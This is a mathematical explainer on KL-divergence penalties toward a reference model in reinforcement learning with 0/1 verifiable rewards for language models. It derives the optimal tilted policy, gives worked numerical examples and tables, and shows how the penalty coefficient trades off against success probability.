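# KL penalties toward a reference model when the reward is 0 or 1

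## What is being maximised, and what do the terms mean?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and programming exercises. The model writes a response to a prompt, the program marks it right or wrong, and training updates the model's weights to make right responses more likely. Many versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty comes from optimal control theory. It reached language models through an earlier kind of training, in which a learned and fallible model of human preferences scored the responses. People who train models on checkable tasks now disagree about whether they need it.

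### Responses, verifiers and success

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in light of the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the response:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

For a given prompt, we can ignore individual tokens and treat the model as a very long list of complete responses, each with its probability. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a *policy*. Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model.

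The *verifier* is whatever assigns the reward. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of how RLVR changes a model's parameters, lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as examples. The reward r(x,y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it does not. Some systems use other values. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system for reasoning models, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) converts such rewards to 0 and 1 by adding one and halving. This halves the gap between success and failure, so the penalty's weight must also be halved to keep the same optimum.

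With a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward of a policy is the chance that one of its responses succeeds. This chance is q for the policy and p for the reference model. Both depend on the prompt, so the reference model may have p = 0.95 on one problem and p = 0.001 on the next. Neither can be observed directly during training. With eight sampled responses per problem, the possible estimates are 0/8, 1/8 and so on up to 8/8.

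The *odds* of success are q/(1−q), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are useful here because, at the exact optimum of the penalised objective, they equal the reference model's log-odds plus a constant. A success probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 0.9 the odds are 9 and the log-odds 2.20, and at 0.99 they are 99 and 4.60. Going from 90% to 99% is therefore a slightly larger step in log-odds than going from 50% to 90%, though it adds far less to the average reward.

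A last measure of success is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent responses succeeds. For a single prompt it equals 1 − (1−q)^k, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 0.65. Pass@1 and pass@k always rise and fall together on a single prompt, but their averages over several prompts can move in opposite directions. For example, a model with q = 0.3 on each of two problems has an average pass@1 of 0.30 and an average pass@10 of 0.97. A model that always solves one of the problems and never solves the other averages 0.50 on both measures, which is a higher pass@1 but a much lower pass@10.

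### KL divergence

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short. For one prompt,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The KL divergence is an average over responses drawn from π. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

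Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, one right and one wrong. The reference model gives the right one with probability 0.1 and the policy gives it with probability 0.5. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

Swapping the two models gives a different answer:

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats.

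People in the field sometimes call KL divergence "KL distance". Lambert describes this usage as colloquial in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because KL divergence does not satisfy the formal properties of a distance.

The asymmetry is extreme when the policy gives the right response every time. KL(π‖π_ref) is then log(1/0.1), or 2.303 nats, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite, because the reference model still produces the wrong response nine times in ten and the policy gives that response probability zero. RLVR uses a penalty of the form KL(π‖π_ref), so the policy can stop producing any of the reference model's responses, including all the wrong ones, and the penalty stays finite. The penalty becomes infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the reference model gives probability zero, because the ratio inside the logarithm then has a zero denominator.

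*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that standard language model architectures give every possible response some probability above zero. A policy that always gives the same response therefore has a finite divergence from the reference model, but the divergence is large if the reference model gives that response a tiny probability. If the reference model would produce a certain proof with probability e⁻⁵⁰, a policy that produces that proof every time has a divergence of 50 nats.

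A real prompt has many right responses and many wrong ones. Grouping them into two outcomes, as the example does, gives the smallest KL divergence that a policy with a given q can have. The actual divergence equals this minimum when the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within each group, and is larger otherwise.

### The objective

For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

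J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π[r] is the average reward under the policy, which is q, and β is the *KL coefficient*, the weight on the penalty. A larger β pulls harder toward the reference model. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), a paper on scheduling training problems by difficulty, states the RLVR objective in this form, with r equal to 0 or 1.

The numbers from the two-response example show what β does. The reference model again succeeds with probability 0.1.

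| Success probability q | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | J with β = 0.1 | J with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.449 | −0.011 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.724 | −0.858 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 0.770 | −1.303 |

The task is the same in both columns of the table. With β = 0.1, each step toward perfect success raises the objective. With β = 1, a policy that gets half its answers right has a lower objective than the reference model, which gets a tenth right.

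Training covers many prompts, so the full objective is the average of J over the prompts in the training set:

E_x[ E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)) ].

The same β applies to every prompt, however hard or easy the reference model finds it.

### How training approaches the maximum

The policy that maximises J has a simple formula, but a network's weights can't be set directly to produce it. Training instead moves toward it by *policy gradients*. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the weights θ is E[ r(x,y)·∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ]. Training estimates this by sampling responses and scoring them, then adjusts the weights to make the responses with reward 1 more probable. The same samples can be used to estimate the KL divergence. Both models compute the log-probability of each response, and the estimate is the average of the log-probability under π minus that under π_ref. The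 result is approximate because training uses few samples and a finite number of steps, and because a network of a given size may be unable to represent the optimal distribution.

For years the usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and which trains a second network, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. The prediction serves as a baseline: a response counts as good if it beats what the network expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid the second network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. Each response receives the score

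A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and every token in the response shares that score. If two responses out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

The two algorithms also put the KL penalty in different places. In PPO as usually applied to language models, the penalty is part of the reward at each token. GRPO scores the responses without the penalty, then subtracts an estimate of the divergence as a separate term in the objective. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a β of 0.04, though its rewards in that run came from a learned model, not a verifier. The reference model can also change during training, as in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025),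 which replaced it from time to time with the latest policy. The mathematics is simplest when π_ref is fixed, so what follows assumes this unless stated otherwise.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty began as a way to make control problems solvable. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that, when left alone, moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. A controller can rescale these probabilities, though a transition with probability zero stays at zero. The penalty for rescaling is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. Each move incurs a penalty equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the controller changed the probability of the state that comes up, and the divergence is the expected value of this penalty. Todorov chose it for convenience, because it gives an explicit formula for the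 optimal control and makes the central equation of the problem linear.

Kappen had derived related results for continuous-time systems using a different method. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) later showed in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* that his method was a special case of the same theory, and named the whole class "KL control problems". They minimised a KL divergence plus an expected cost. If the cost is the negative of the reward, this is equivalent to maximising J with β = 1.

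*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to pretrained sequence generators. The networks had learned from data to write melodies and, in a separate application, molecules as strings of characters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the melodies for obeying rules of music theory, while the KL term kept the network close to what it had learned. Training maximised E[r]/c − KL, which has the same optimum as J with β = c. The paper uses the penalty mainly because hand-made rewards of this kind "cannot be fully trusted", rather than for convenience. Rules of music theory do not capture what makes a tune pleasant.

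The same worry applies more strongly to a reward that is a neural network. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and then trained the language model GPT-2 to score well with the reward model. From each score they subtracted β·log(π/π_ref), whose average is the KL penalty. They gave three reasons for including this term. It rewards variety in the output, and it keeps the policy within the range of texts on which the reward model is valid. In the tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, it also helped define the task, because nothing else in the reward favoured coherence or staying on topic.

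The penalty became standard for the second reason. A reward model learns from a limited set of texts and makes mistakes outside it, and a policy optimised strongly for reward will exploit those mistakes. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it can produce repeated text and nonsense. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, a KL penalty toward a reference policy is still the most popular safeguard in training from human feedback.

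### Why its use with verifiers is in dispute

A program that compares a final answer with the correct one has little or no such weakness, so the main reason for the penalty seems not to apply. *DAPO* omits the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary here, though it suits training from human feedback. Dymetman says that Liu and colleagues (2025) also advocate omitting it.

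Others keep the penalty for reasons that have little to do with reward models. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, keeps it because its rewards are only partly verifiable. An action that matches a human demonstration is right, but one that differs may also be right. *APO* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, cites the loss of earlier abilities when models are trained without the penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of verifiers that make errors, recommends the penalty for stability but warns that it cannot replace a good reward signal.

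Part of this disagreement depends on how real training runs behave, but part of it is arithmetic. Given a reference model that succeeds with probability p, and a coefficient β, how much does the KL term lower the trained model's probability of success?

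## Which policy maximises a 0/1 reward minus a KL penalty?

To see how much the KL penalty lowers the success probability q, we need the policy that maximises J(π) = q − β·KL(π‖π_ref). For one prompt, a policy is a probability distribution over responses, and there are far too many possible responses of a few hundred tokens to list. But when the reward is 0 or 1, the problem reduces to choosing a single number, q.

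From here on, p, the reference model's probability of success, is strictly between 0 and 1. The reference model is already the best policy in the two excluded cases. If p = 0, any policy that can succeed has an infinite KL penalty, and if p = 1, the reference model already gets the maximum reward with no penalty.

### From many responses to one number

Imagine drawing a response in two stages. A biased coin decides whether the response will be right, and a second draw then picks one of the right responses or one of the wrong ones. Language models do not generate text this way, but every distribution over responses has an equivalent two-stage description. For a right response,

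π(y) = q·π(y | right) and π_ref(y) = p·π_ref(y | right).

The logarithm inside the KL divergence therefore has two parts:

log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = log(q/p) + log( π(y | right)/π_ref(y | right) ).

For a wrong response the same holds with 1−q and 1−p in place of q and p. Averaging over responses drawn from π gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = d(q‖p) + q·KL_right + (1−q)·KL_wrong,

where d(q‖p) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)) is the divergence between two coins, one landing on "right" with probability q and the other with probability p. KL_right is the divergence between the policy and the reference model when we look only at right responses, and KL_wrong is the same for wrong ones. This split is the *chain rule* for KL divergence.

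The reward depends only on q. KL_right and KL_wrong add to the penalty without adding to the reward, so the best policy makes both zero by keeping the reference model's relative probabilities among the right answers and among the wrong answers. Suppose a prompt has two right answers that the reference model finds equally likely. A policy that always gives the first has a KL_right of log 2, or 0.693 nats, but gets the same reward as a policy that gives each answer half the time.

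The argument holds for any grouping in which all members of a group earn the same reward. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) applies it to software agents, where many different texts can stand for the same action. The argument fails when the reward also depends on how the response is written. If a long correct solution earns 0.9 and a short one earns 1, the correct responses no longer form one group, and the optimal policy shifts probability toward the short ones.

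With the inner terms at zero, what remains is to maximise

q − β·d(q‖p)

over q between 0 and 1. The derivative of d(q‖p) with respect to q is the difference between the log-odds of q and the log-odds of p. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

log( q/(1−q) ) = log( p/(1−p) ) + 1/β.

The second derivative is −β/(q(1−q)), which is always negative, so this is the only maximum. Raising q by a small amount adds the same amount to the reward, whatever q is, and adds to the penalty at a rate of β times how far the log-odds of q have already moved from their value under the reference model. The two balance when the log-odds have moved by 1/β.

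In terms of odds, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of success by e^{1/β}. Solving for the probability gives

q_β = p·e^{1/β} / (1 − p + p·e^{1/β}).

Of the four values of q listed in the earlier example with p = 0.1, the best at β = 1 was the one that left the reference model unchanged. The true maximum lies between two of those values. Multiplying the reference odds of 1/9 by 2.718 gives odds of 0.302, or a success probability of 0.232. The objective there is 0.159, compared with 0.100 for the reference model, so even this heavy penalty allows some improvement.

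Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a general form of this result for any two reward values. The odds of success rise by a factor of e^{(r₊ − r₋)/β}, where r₊ is the reward for success and r₋ the reward for failure. With rewards of +1 and −1, the factor is e^{2/β}.

### The formula for each response

The success probability determines the rest of the policy. Every right response has its reference probability multiplied by q_β/p, and every wrong response by (1−q_β)/(1−p). Write Z for 1 − p + p·e^{1/β}. Substituting the formula for q_β turns the two factors into e^{1/β}/Z and 1/Z, and one expression then covers both:

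π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This policy is called the *tilted reference*, and in physics its form is known as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. It is optimal for any reward with an upper limit, not only for rewards of 0 and 1, if Z is defined generally as the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses.

The general proof, which Dymetman gives in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, needs no calculus. Take any policy π and write out its divergence from π*:

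KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ log(π/π_ref) ] − E_π[r]/β + log Z = log Z − J(π)/β.

Rearranging this gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique maximiser.

The two derivations fit together. Since π* has the reference model's relative probabilities within each group, applying the chain rule to KL(π‖π*) gives

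KL(π‖π*) = d(q‖q_β) + q·KL_right + (1−q)·KL_wrong.

A policy can therefore fall short of the optimum in two ways. Its success probability can differ from q_β, or it can distribute probability differently from π* among responses that earn the same reward. In both cases the loss in J is β KL(π‖π*). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to turn maximising J into a sampling problem. A method that draws responses from a distribution close to π* has an objective close to the maximum. It also follows that when a network cannot represent π*, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*).

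Rejection sampling can draw responses exactly from the tilted reference π*. The procedure draws a response from the reference model and keeps it if it is right. It keeps a wrong response with probability e^{−1/β}, and otherwise discards it and draws again. At β = 1 it keeps 37% of the wrong responses, and at β = 0.25 it keeps 1.8%. Rohatgi and colleagues describe this kind of rejection sampling as a baseline. It needs no training, but each use of the model may take many draws, especially on a hard prompt with a small β.

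Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, concludes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered a formula that control theorists already had. He also proves a version of the chain-rule result for general rewards, which shows that the tilted reference π* has the smallest divergence from the reference model among all policies with the same average reward.

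### The value of the optimum

At π = π* the divergence in the identity is zero, so the largest possible value of the objective is

J(π*) = β·log( 1 − p + p·e^{1/β} ).

The maximum objective is lower than the optimal policy's success probability because it subtracts the KL penalty. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds 99.96% of the time, but its objective is 0.770.

Putting the reference model itself into the identity shows how much there is to gain. Its average reward is p and its penalty is zero, so

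J(π*) = p + β·KL(π_ref‖π*).

This divergence has the reference model first, the reverse of the order in the penalty. When β is large, Zhang's approximation for general rewards becomes p + p(1−p)/(2β) for a reward of 0 or 1. The possible gain is then greatest on prompts where the reference model succeeds half the time, and it shrinks toward zero as the model's success rate approaches 0 or 1. When β is small, the value is close to 1 − β·log(1/p), which is the objective of a policy that always succeeds and gives correct responses in the same proportions as the reference model.

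The formula is harder to use when p is unknown. One approach is to sample several responses from the reference model, average e^{r/β} over them, and take β times the logarithm of that average. Zhang shows that, on average, this estimate is never above the true value, and points out that a small β makes the estimate more sensitive to rare successes. For example, if p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, eight samples all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The estimate is then 0, while the true value is 0.770.

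### Five responses

Dymetman uses an example with five possible responses, of which the first three are right. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so p = 0.5. At β = 1, Z is 0.5 + 0.5·2.718 = 1.859. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the probability of each right response by 2.718/1.859 = 1.462 and that of each wrong one by 1/1.859 = 0.538. At β = 0.25, Z is 27.80 and the factors are 1.964 and 0.036.

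| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.196 |
| y₂ | 1 | 0.220 | 0.322 | 0.432 |
| y₃ | 1 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 0.354 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.009 |
| y₅ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.009 |
| Success probability | | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.982 |

In every column, the second response is 2.2 times as probable as the first, and the third is 1.8 times as probable. Changing β moves probability between the right and wrong groups but doesn't change the ratios within either group. As β shrinks further, the probabilities of the three right responses approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are their probabilities under the reference model conditioned on the response being right.

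The exact optimum raises the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by the same proportion. This is easy to get wrong, because reinforcement learning has a reputation for making likely answers more likely. The absolute increase is larger for y₂, at 0.212 compared with 0.096 for y₁ when β = 0.25.

Two policies with the same success rate can have very different objectives. A policy that always gives y₁ succeeds every time, but its divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.10) = 2.303 nats. At β = 0.25 its objective is 1 − 0.25·2.303 = 0.424, which is 0.407 below the maximum of 0.831. The identity gives the same gap, as β times the policy's divergence from π*, which is log(1/0.196) = 1.628 nats. The conditioned reference also succeeds every time, but its divergence from the reference model is only log 2, so its objective is 0.827.

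The ratios between right answers stay fixed because the 0/1 reward scores those answers equally, and the KL penalty alone does not guarantee this. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the same objective with a different reward, the log-probability that the reference model gives the response. The same formula then raises every reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1 this squares the probabilities before rescaling, so a ratio of 2.2 between two responses becomes 4.84, and likely responses become more likely.

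### The optimum token by token

A trained model can match π* only by having the right probabilities for each next token. Let s be a *prefix*, meaning the prompt and whatever part of the response exists so far. Let p(s) be the chance that the reference model, continuing from s, ends with a right response. Define

Z(s) = 1 − p(s) + p(s)·e^{1/β}.

For the prompt alone, Z(s) is the Z in the previous formulas. For a finished response, p(s) is 0 or 1, so Z(s) is 1 or e^{1/β}, respectively.

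Now add up π* over all the responses that begin with s. Of the probability that the reference model gives to these responses, a share p(s) belongs to right ones and gains the factor e^{1/β}, and the rest is unchanged. After division by the overall Z, the total is the reference probability of s times Z(s)/Z. The probability of a token a after s is the total for the longer prefix divided by the total for the shorter one:

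π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · Z(sa)/Z(s).

A token becomes more likely if it raises the reference model's chance of eventual success, and less likely if it lowers that chance. When we multiply the conditional token probabilities along a response, each intermediate Z appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The last and first terms remain and give the factor exp(r/β)/Z, as in the formula for whole responses.

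Rohatgi and colleagues state the rule for general rewards, replacing Z(s) with the expected value of exp(r/β) under the reference model. The *soft value* β·log Z(s) is the largest expected reward, minus KL penalties on the remaining tokens, that a policy can achieve from s onward. At each token, the log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference model equals the change in soft value divided by β, and these changes add up along the response. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes these token identities as standard.

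To illustrate the rule with a small tree, suppose the first token is either A or B. The reference model picks A with probability 0.9 and then succeeds 10% of the time. It picks B with probability 0.1 and then succeeds 80% of the time. Its overall success probability is p = 0.9·0.1 + 0.1·0.8 = 0.17. With β = 0.5, e^{1/β} is 7.389 and Z for the bare prompt is 2.086.

| First token | Reference probability | Later success, reference | Z after the token | Optimal probability | Later success, optimum |
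|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.639 | 0.707 | 0.451 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.80 | 6.111 | 0.293 | 0.967 |

The probability of B rises from 0.1 to 0.1·6.111/2.086 = 0.293. The overall success probability becomes 0.707·0.451 + 0.293·0.967 = 0.602. Multiplying the original odds of 0.17/0.83 by 7.389 gives the same probability.

As β approaches zero, the probability that the first token is B rises only to 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. A remains the more likely first token, even though the reference model usually fails after it, because the optimal policy changes the later tokens too. With a very small β, the policy almost always succeeds after either first token, so avoiding A brings hardly any extra reward. The split between A and B then approaches the split among the reference model's correct responses, where those beginning with A have a total probability of 0.09 and those beginning with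 B have 0.08.

Anyone who knew Z(s) at every prefix could sample from π* one token at a time without training anything. But computing Z(s) means averaging over every possible continuation, and the errors in learned approximations build up. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the reference model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and only strings without c are acceptable. The correct sampler chooses a and b equally often, but if the estimate of Z(s) is 10% too high after each a, the sampler chooses a with probability 0.524. After 1,000 letters, the expected number of a's is 24 too high, compared with a standard deviation of about 16, so an error that is hardly noticeable at one step visibly changes the distribution.

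The factorisation also assumes that the policy chooses everything that affects the reward. Agents that use tools may break this assumption, because a search engine or a simulated environment can respond at random. Zhang considers a policy with only one available action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, so every feasible policy succeeds half the time. Applying the response formula to the whole episode at β = 1 gives a success probability of 0.731, which is impossible because the policy cannot bias the coin. The correct calculation takes an ordinary average over the environment's random responses and tilts only the policy's own choices.

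### Why exponentiated advantages give a different policy

Some training methods use a similar-looking rule that replaces soft values with quantities that are easier to estimate. They start from the *sampler*, the model that produced the training responses. The *advantage* of a token is the amount by which it changes the chance of success, assuming that the sampler writes the rest. If the sampler in the tree is the reference model, the advantage of B is 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63 and that of A is 0.10 − 0.17 = −0.07. The methods then aim for token probabilities proportional to

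sampler probability × exp(advantage/β).

This is one step of *policy mirror descent*. It is the exact optimum of a smaller problem, in which the policy chooses the distribution of one token, the penalty applies only to that token, and the sampler generates the rest of the response. Solving the smaller problem separately at every token does not in general solve the original one. In the tree, the probability of B is as follows.

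| β | One-step rule | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.470 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0.471 |

At β = 0.5 the one-step rule and the exact optimum barely differ. At β = 0.1 the one-step rule almost never chooses A, while the exact optimum chooses it more than half the time. The one-step rule uses the reference model's 10% success rate after A, but a policy trained at β = 0.1 would succeed after A more than 99.9% of the time. Subtracting the KL penalty for that policy's later choices gives a soft value of 0.770 after A and 0.978 after B. The gap between them is 0.208, whereas the one-step rule uses a gap of 0.7 and divides it by the same small β before exponentiating.

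Both rules give the same probabilities for the final token, because no token follows it, but they differ on earlier tokens. Zhang expresses the difference through the normalisers, the numbers that make the token probabilities add up to 1 at each prefix. Multiplying one-step probabilities along a response leaves a product of these normalisers, whereas the exact formula has one Z for the whole prompt. The two distributions match only if the product is the same for every response. In the tree at β = 0.5, they do not match, because the normaliser is 1.342 after A and 1.234 after B. As a result, the one-step rule changes the ratio between right responses beginning with A and right responses beginning with B from 1.125 to 1.034, whereas the exact optimum leaves it unchanged.

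Tomihari and Sato find a related obstacle. Raising a model's next-token probabilities to a power does not give the same distribution as raising the probabilities of whole responses to that power, because the correct adjustment for each token depends on what can follow it.

The one-step rule still has practical advantages. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) trains toward it without a separate network for predicting rewards. Zhang does the same from a single response per prompt, which is useful when an agent takes minutes to finish a task. These methods also take the sampler as the new reference for each update, so they do not try to reach the optimum for one fixed reference model in a single step, and the formula for that optimum does not describe the policy they aim for.

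Ordinary policy gradients also use the sampler's advantages, but only to choose the direction of a small step, and training then estimates the advantages again. When the objective includes the KL penalty to a fixed reference model, π* remains the policy with the highest value, but training may take a long time to approach it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-prompt problem on which gradient ascent, even with exact gradients, needs exponentially many steps to come close to the best reward.

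## How much success probability does a given KL coefficient sacrifice?

Even a training run that reached the exact optimum would leave some failures, because π* gives every wrong response a positive probability. Without the penalty, the best possible success probability would be 1. The penalty therefore gives up 1 − q_β on a prompt, an amount known here as the *sacrifice*. Substituting the formula for q_β gives

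1 − q_β = 1 / ( 1 + (p/(1−p))·e^{1/β} ).

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) derives the same relation from a more general problem, in which training maximises pass@k minus a KL penalty. When k = 1, β times the rise in log-odds equals 1 at the optimum.

For small β the exponential dominates the denominator, and the sacrifice is close to

((1−p)/p)·e^{−1/β}.

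This expression equals the odds of failure at the optimum, so it is always larger than the sacrifice. Its relative error is about 0.5% when the sacrifice is 0.5%, and nearly 50% when the sacrifice is about a third.

The table lists the exact sacrifice for five coefficients and four reference success probabilities.

| p | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
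| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.400 | 0.0045 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.312 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999997 | 0.99985 | 0.978 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴²⁹ |

Most entries are close to 0 or 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds 99.55% of the time on a prompt that the reference model solves 1% of the time (p = 0.01). It succeeds 69% of the time when p = 10⁻⁴ and only 2% of the time when p = 10⁻⁶, though that is still more than 20,000 times the reference model's rate.

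The sacrifice depends much more on the coefficient than on the prompt. Making a prompt a hundred times harder multiplies a small sacrifice by about a hundred, while lowering β from 0.1 to 0.04 divides it by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04. At that value, the optimal policy would fail fewer than twice in 100,000 attempts even where the reference model succeeds once in a million. At 0.001, the sacrifice is practically zero.

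These figures describe the exact optimum for a single prompt. Training software does not always apply the coefficient as the formula assumes, and an average over many prompts can hide a large sacrifice on a few of them.

### The threshold

The optimal policy succeeds exactly half the time when its log-odds are zero. This happens when 1/β equals the reference model's log-odds of failure:

β = 1 / ln((1−p)/p).

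If the reference model's success probability p is less than one half, the optimal policy succeeds more than half the time only when β is below a threshold. That threshold is 0.218 for p = 0.01, 0.109 for p = 10⁻⁴ and 0.072 for p = 10⁻⁶. If p is already above one half, there is no threshold, because the optimal policy stays above 50% at every β.

The threshold falls slowly as prompts get harder, because it depends on the logarithm of p. On hard prompts, the optimal policy also goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a narrow range of coefficients. Raising its success probability from 10% to 90% always requires 1/β to rise by 2·ln 9, or about 4.39. This means lowering β from 0.417 to 0.147 when p = 0.01, but only from 0.086 to 0.062 when p = 10⁻⁶. On the harder prompt, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the optimal success probability from 2% to 99.8%, so someone who tried only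 those two values might conclude that the penalty either blocks learning or does nothing.

The same equation gives the reference model's success probability p below which the optimal policy for a given β fails more often than it succeeds. This threshold is 1/(1 + e^{1/β}), which is 0.0067 for β = 0.2, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for β = 0.1 and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for β = 0.04. At p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, only about one in a billion batches of 64 responses from the reference model would contain a success. Training would have nothing to reinforce on that prompt unless progress on other prompts first raised its success rate. With β = 0.04, the lack of successful samples is therefore a much more immediate obstacle than the penalty.

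### Lost success and the loss in the objective

The maximum value of the penalised objective J is further below 1 than the success probability is. From the formula for J(π*), the shortfall simplifies to

1 − J(π*) = β·ln(q_β/p),

which is close to β·ln(1/p) once q_β is close to 1. For p = 0.01 the two kinds of loss compare as follows.

| β | Lost success, 1 − q_β | Loss in the objective, 1 − J(π*) | β·ln(1/p) |
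|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 4.605 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.819 | 0.921 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.460 | 0.461 |
| 0.04 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³³ | 0.0046 | 0.0046 |

At β = 0.04, the optimal policy fails about once in 700 million attempts. Its penalised objective is 0.816, which would imply an 18% failure rate if misread as a success rate.

The losses differ so much because the optimum depends on how much penalty a further improvement adds, and by then most of the penalty is already in place. Take p = 0.01 and β = 0.1 again. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time needs a divergence of at least 4.503 nats, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time needs at least 4.593. Moving from the first to the second raises the penalty by 0.0089 and the reward by 0.0090, so the net gain is tiny. Both policies incur the first 0.45 of penalty, so it doesn't affect the comparison.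 Each further tenfold cut in failures raises the extra divergence per unit of added success by another ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Improvement stops when this rate reaches 1/β, so the remaining failure probability is of the order of e^{−1/β}.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method, A*-PO, that estimates the maximum objective J(π*) for each prompt from eight responses of the reference model. Training then needs only one new response per prompt, whose reward is compared with the estimate. The method uses β = 0.5 for the estimate and β = 0.001 for training.

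The larger coefficient makes the estimate less sensitive to rare successes. When one of eight responses succeeds, the estimate is 0.998 with β = 0.001 and 0.29 with β = 0.5. The mismatch between the two coefficients does not shift the training optimum, because subtracting the same number from the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the responses come from the current policy. The smaller coefficient therefore determines how much success probability is sacrificed, and at 0.001 the amount is negligible.

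### Choosing β from a target

The formula can also be solved for β. To give the optimal policy a success probability μ on a prompt, set

β = 1 / ( ln(μ/(1−μ)) − ln(p/(1−p)) ).

Dymetman calculates the KL coefficient β for a target success rate of 90%. β is 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference model succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite and the policy should not move. No positive β gives a target below the reference model's success rate or exactly 100%.

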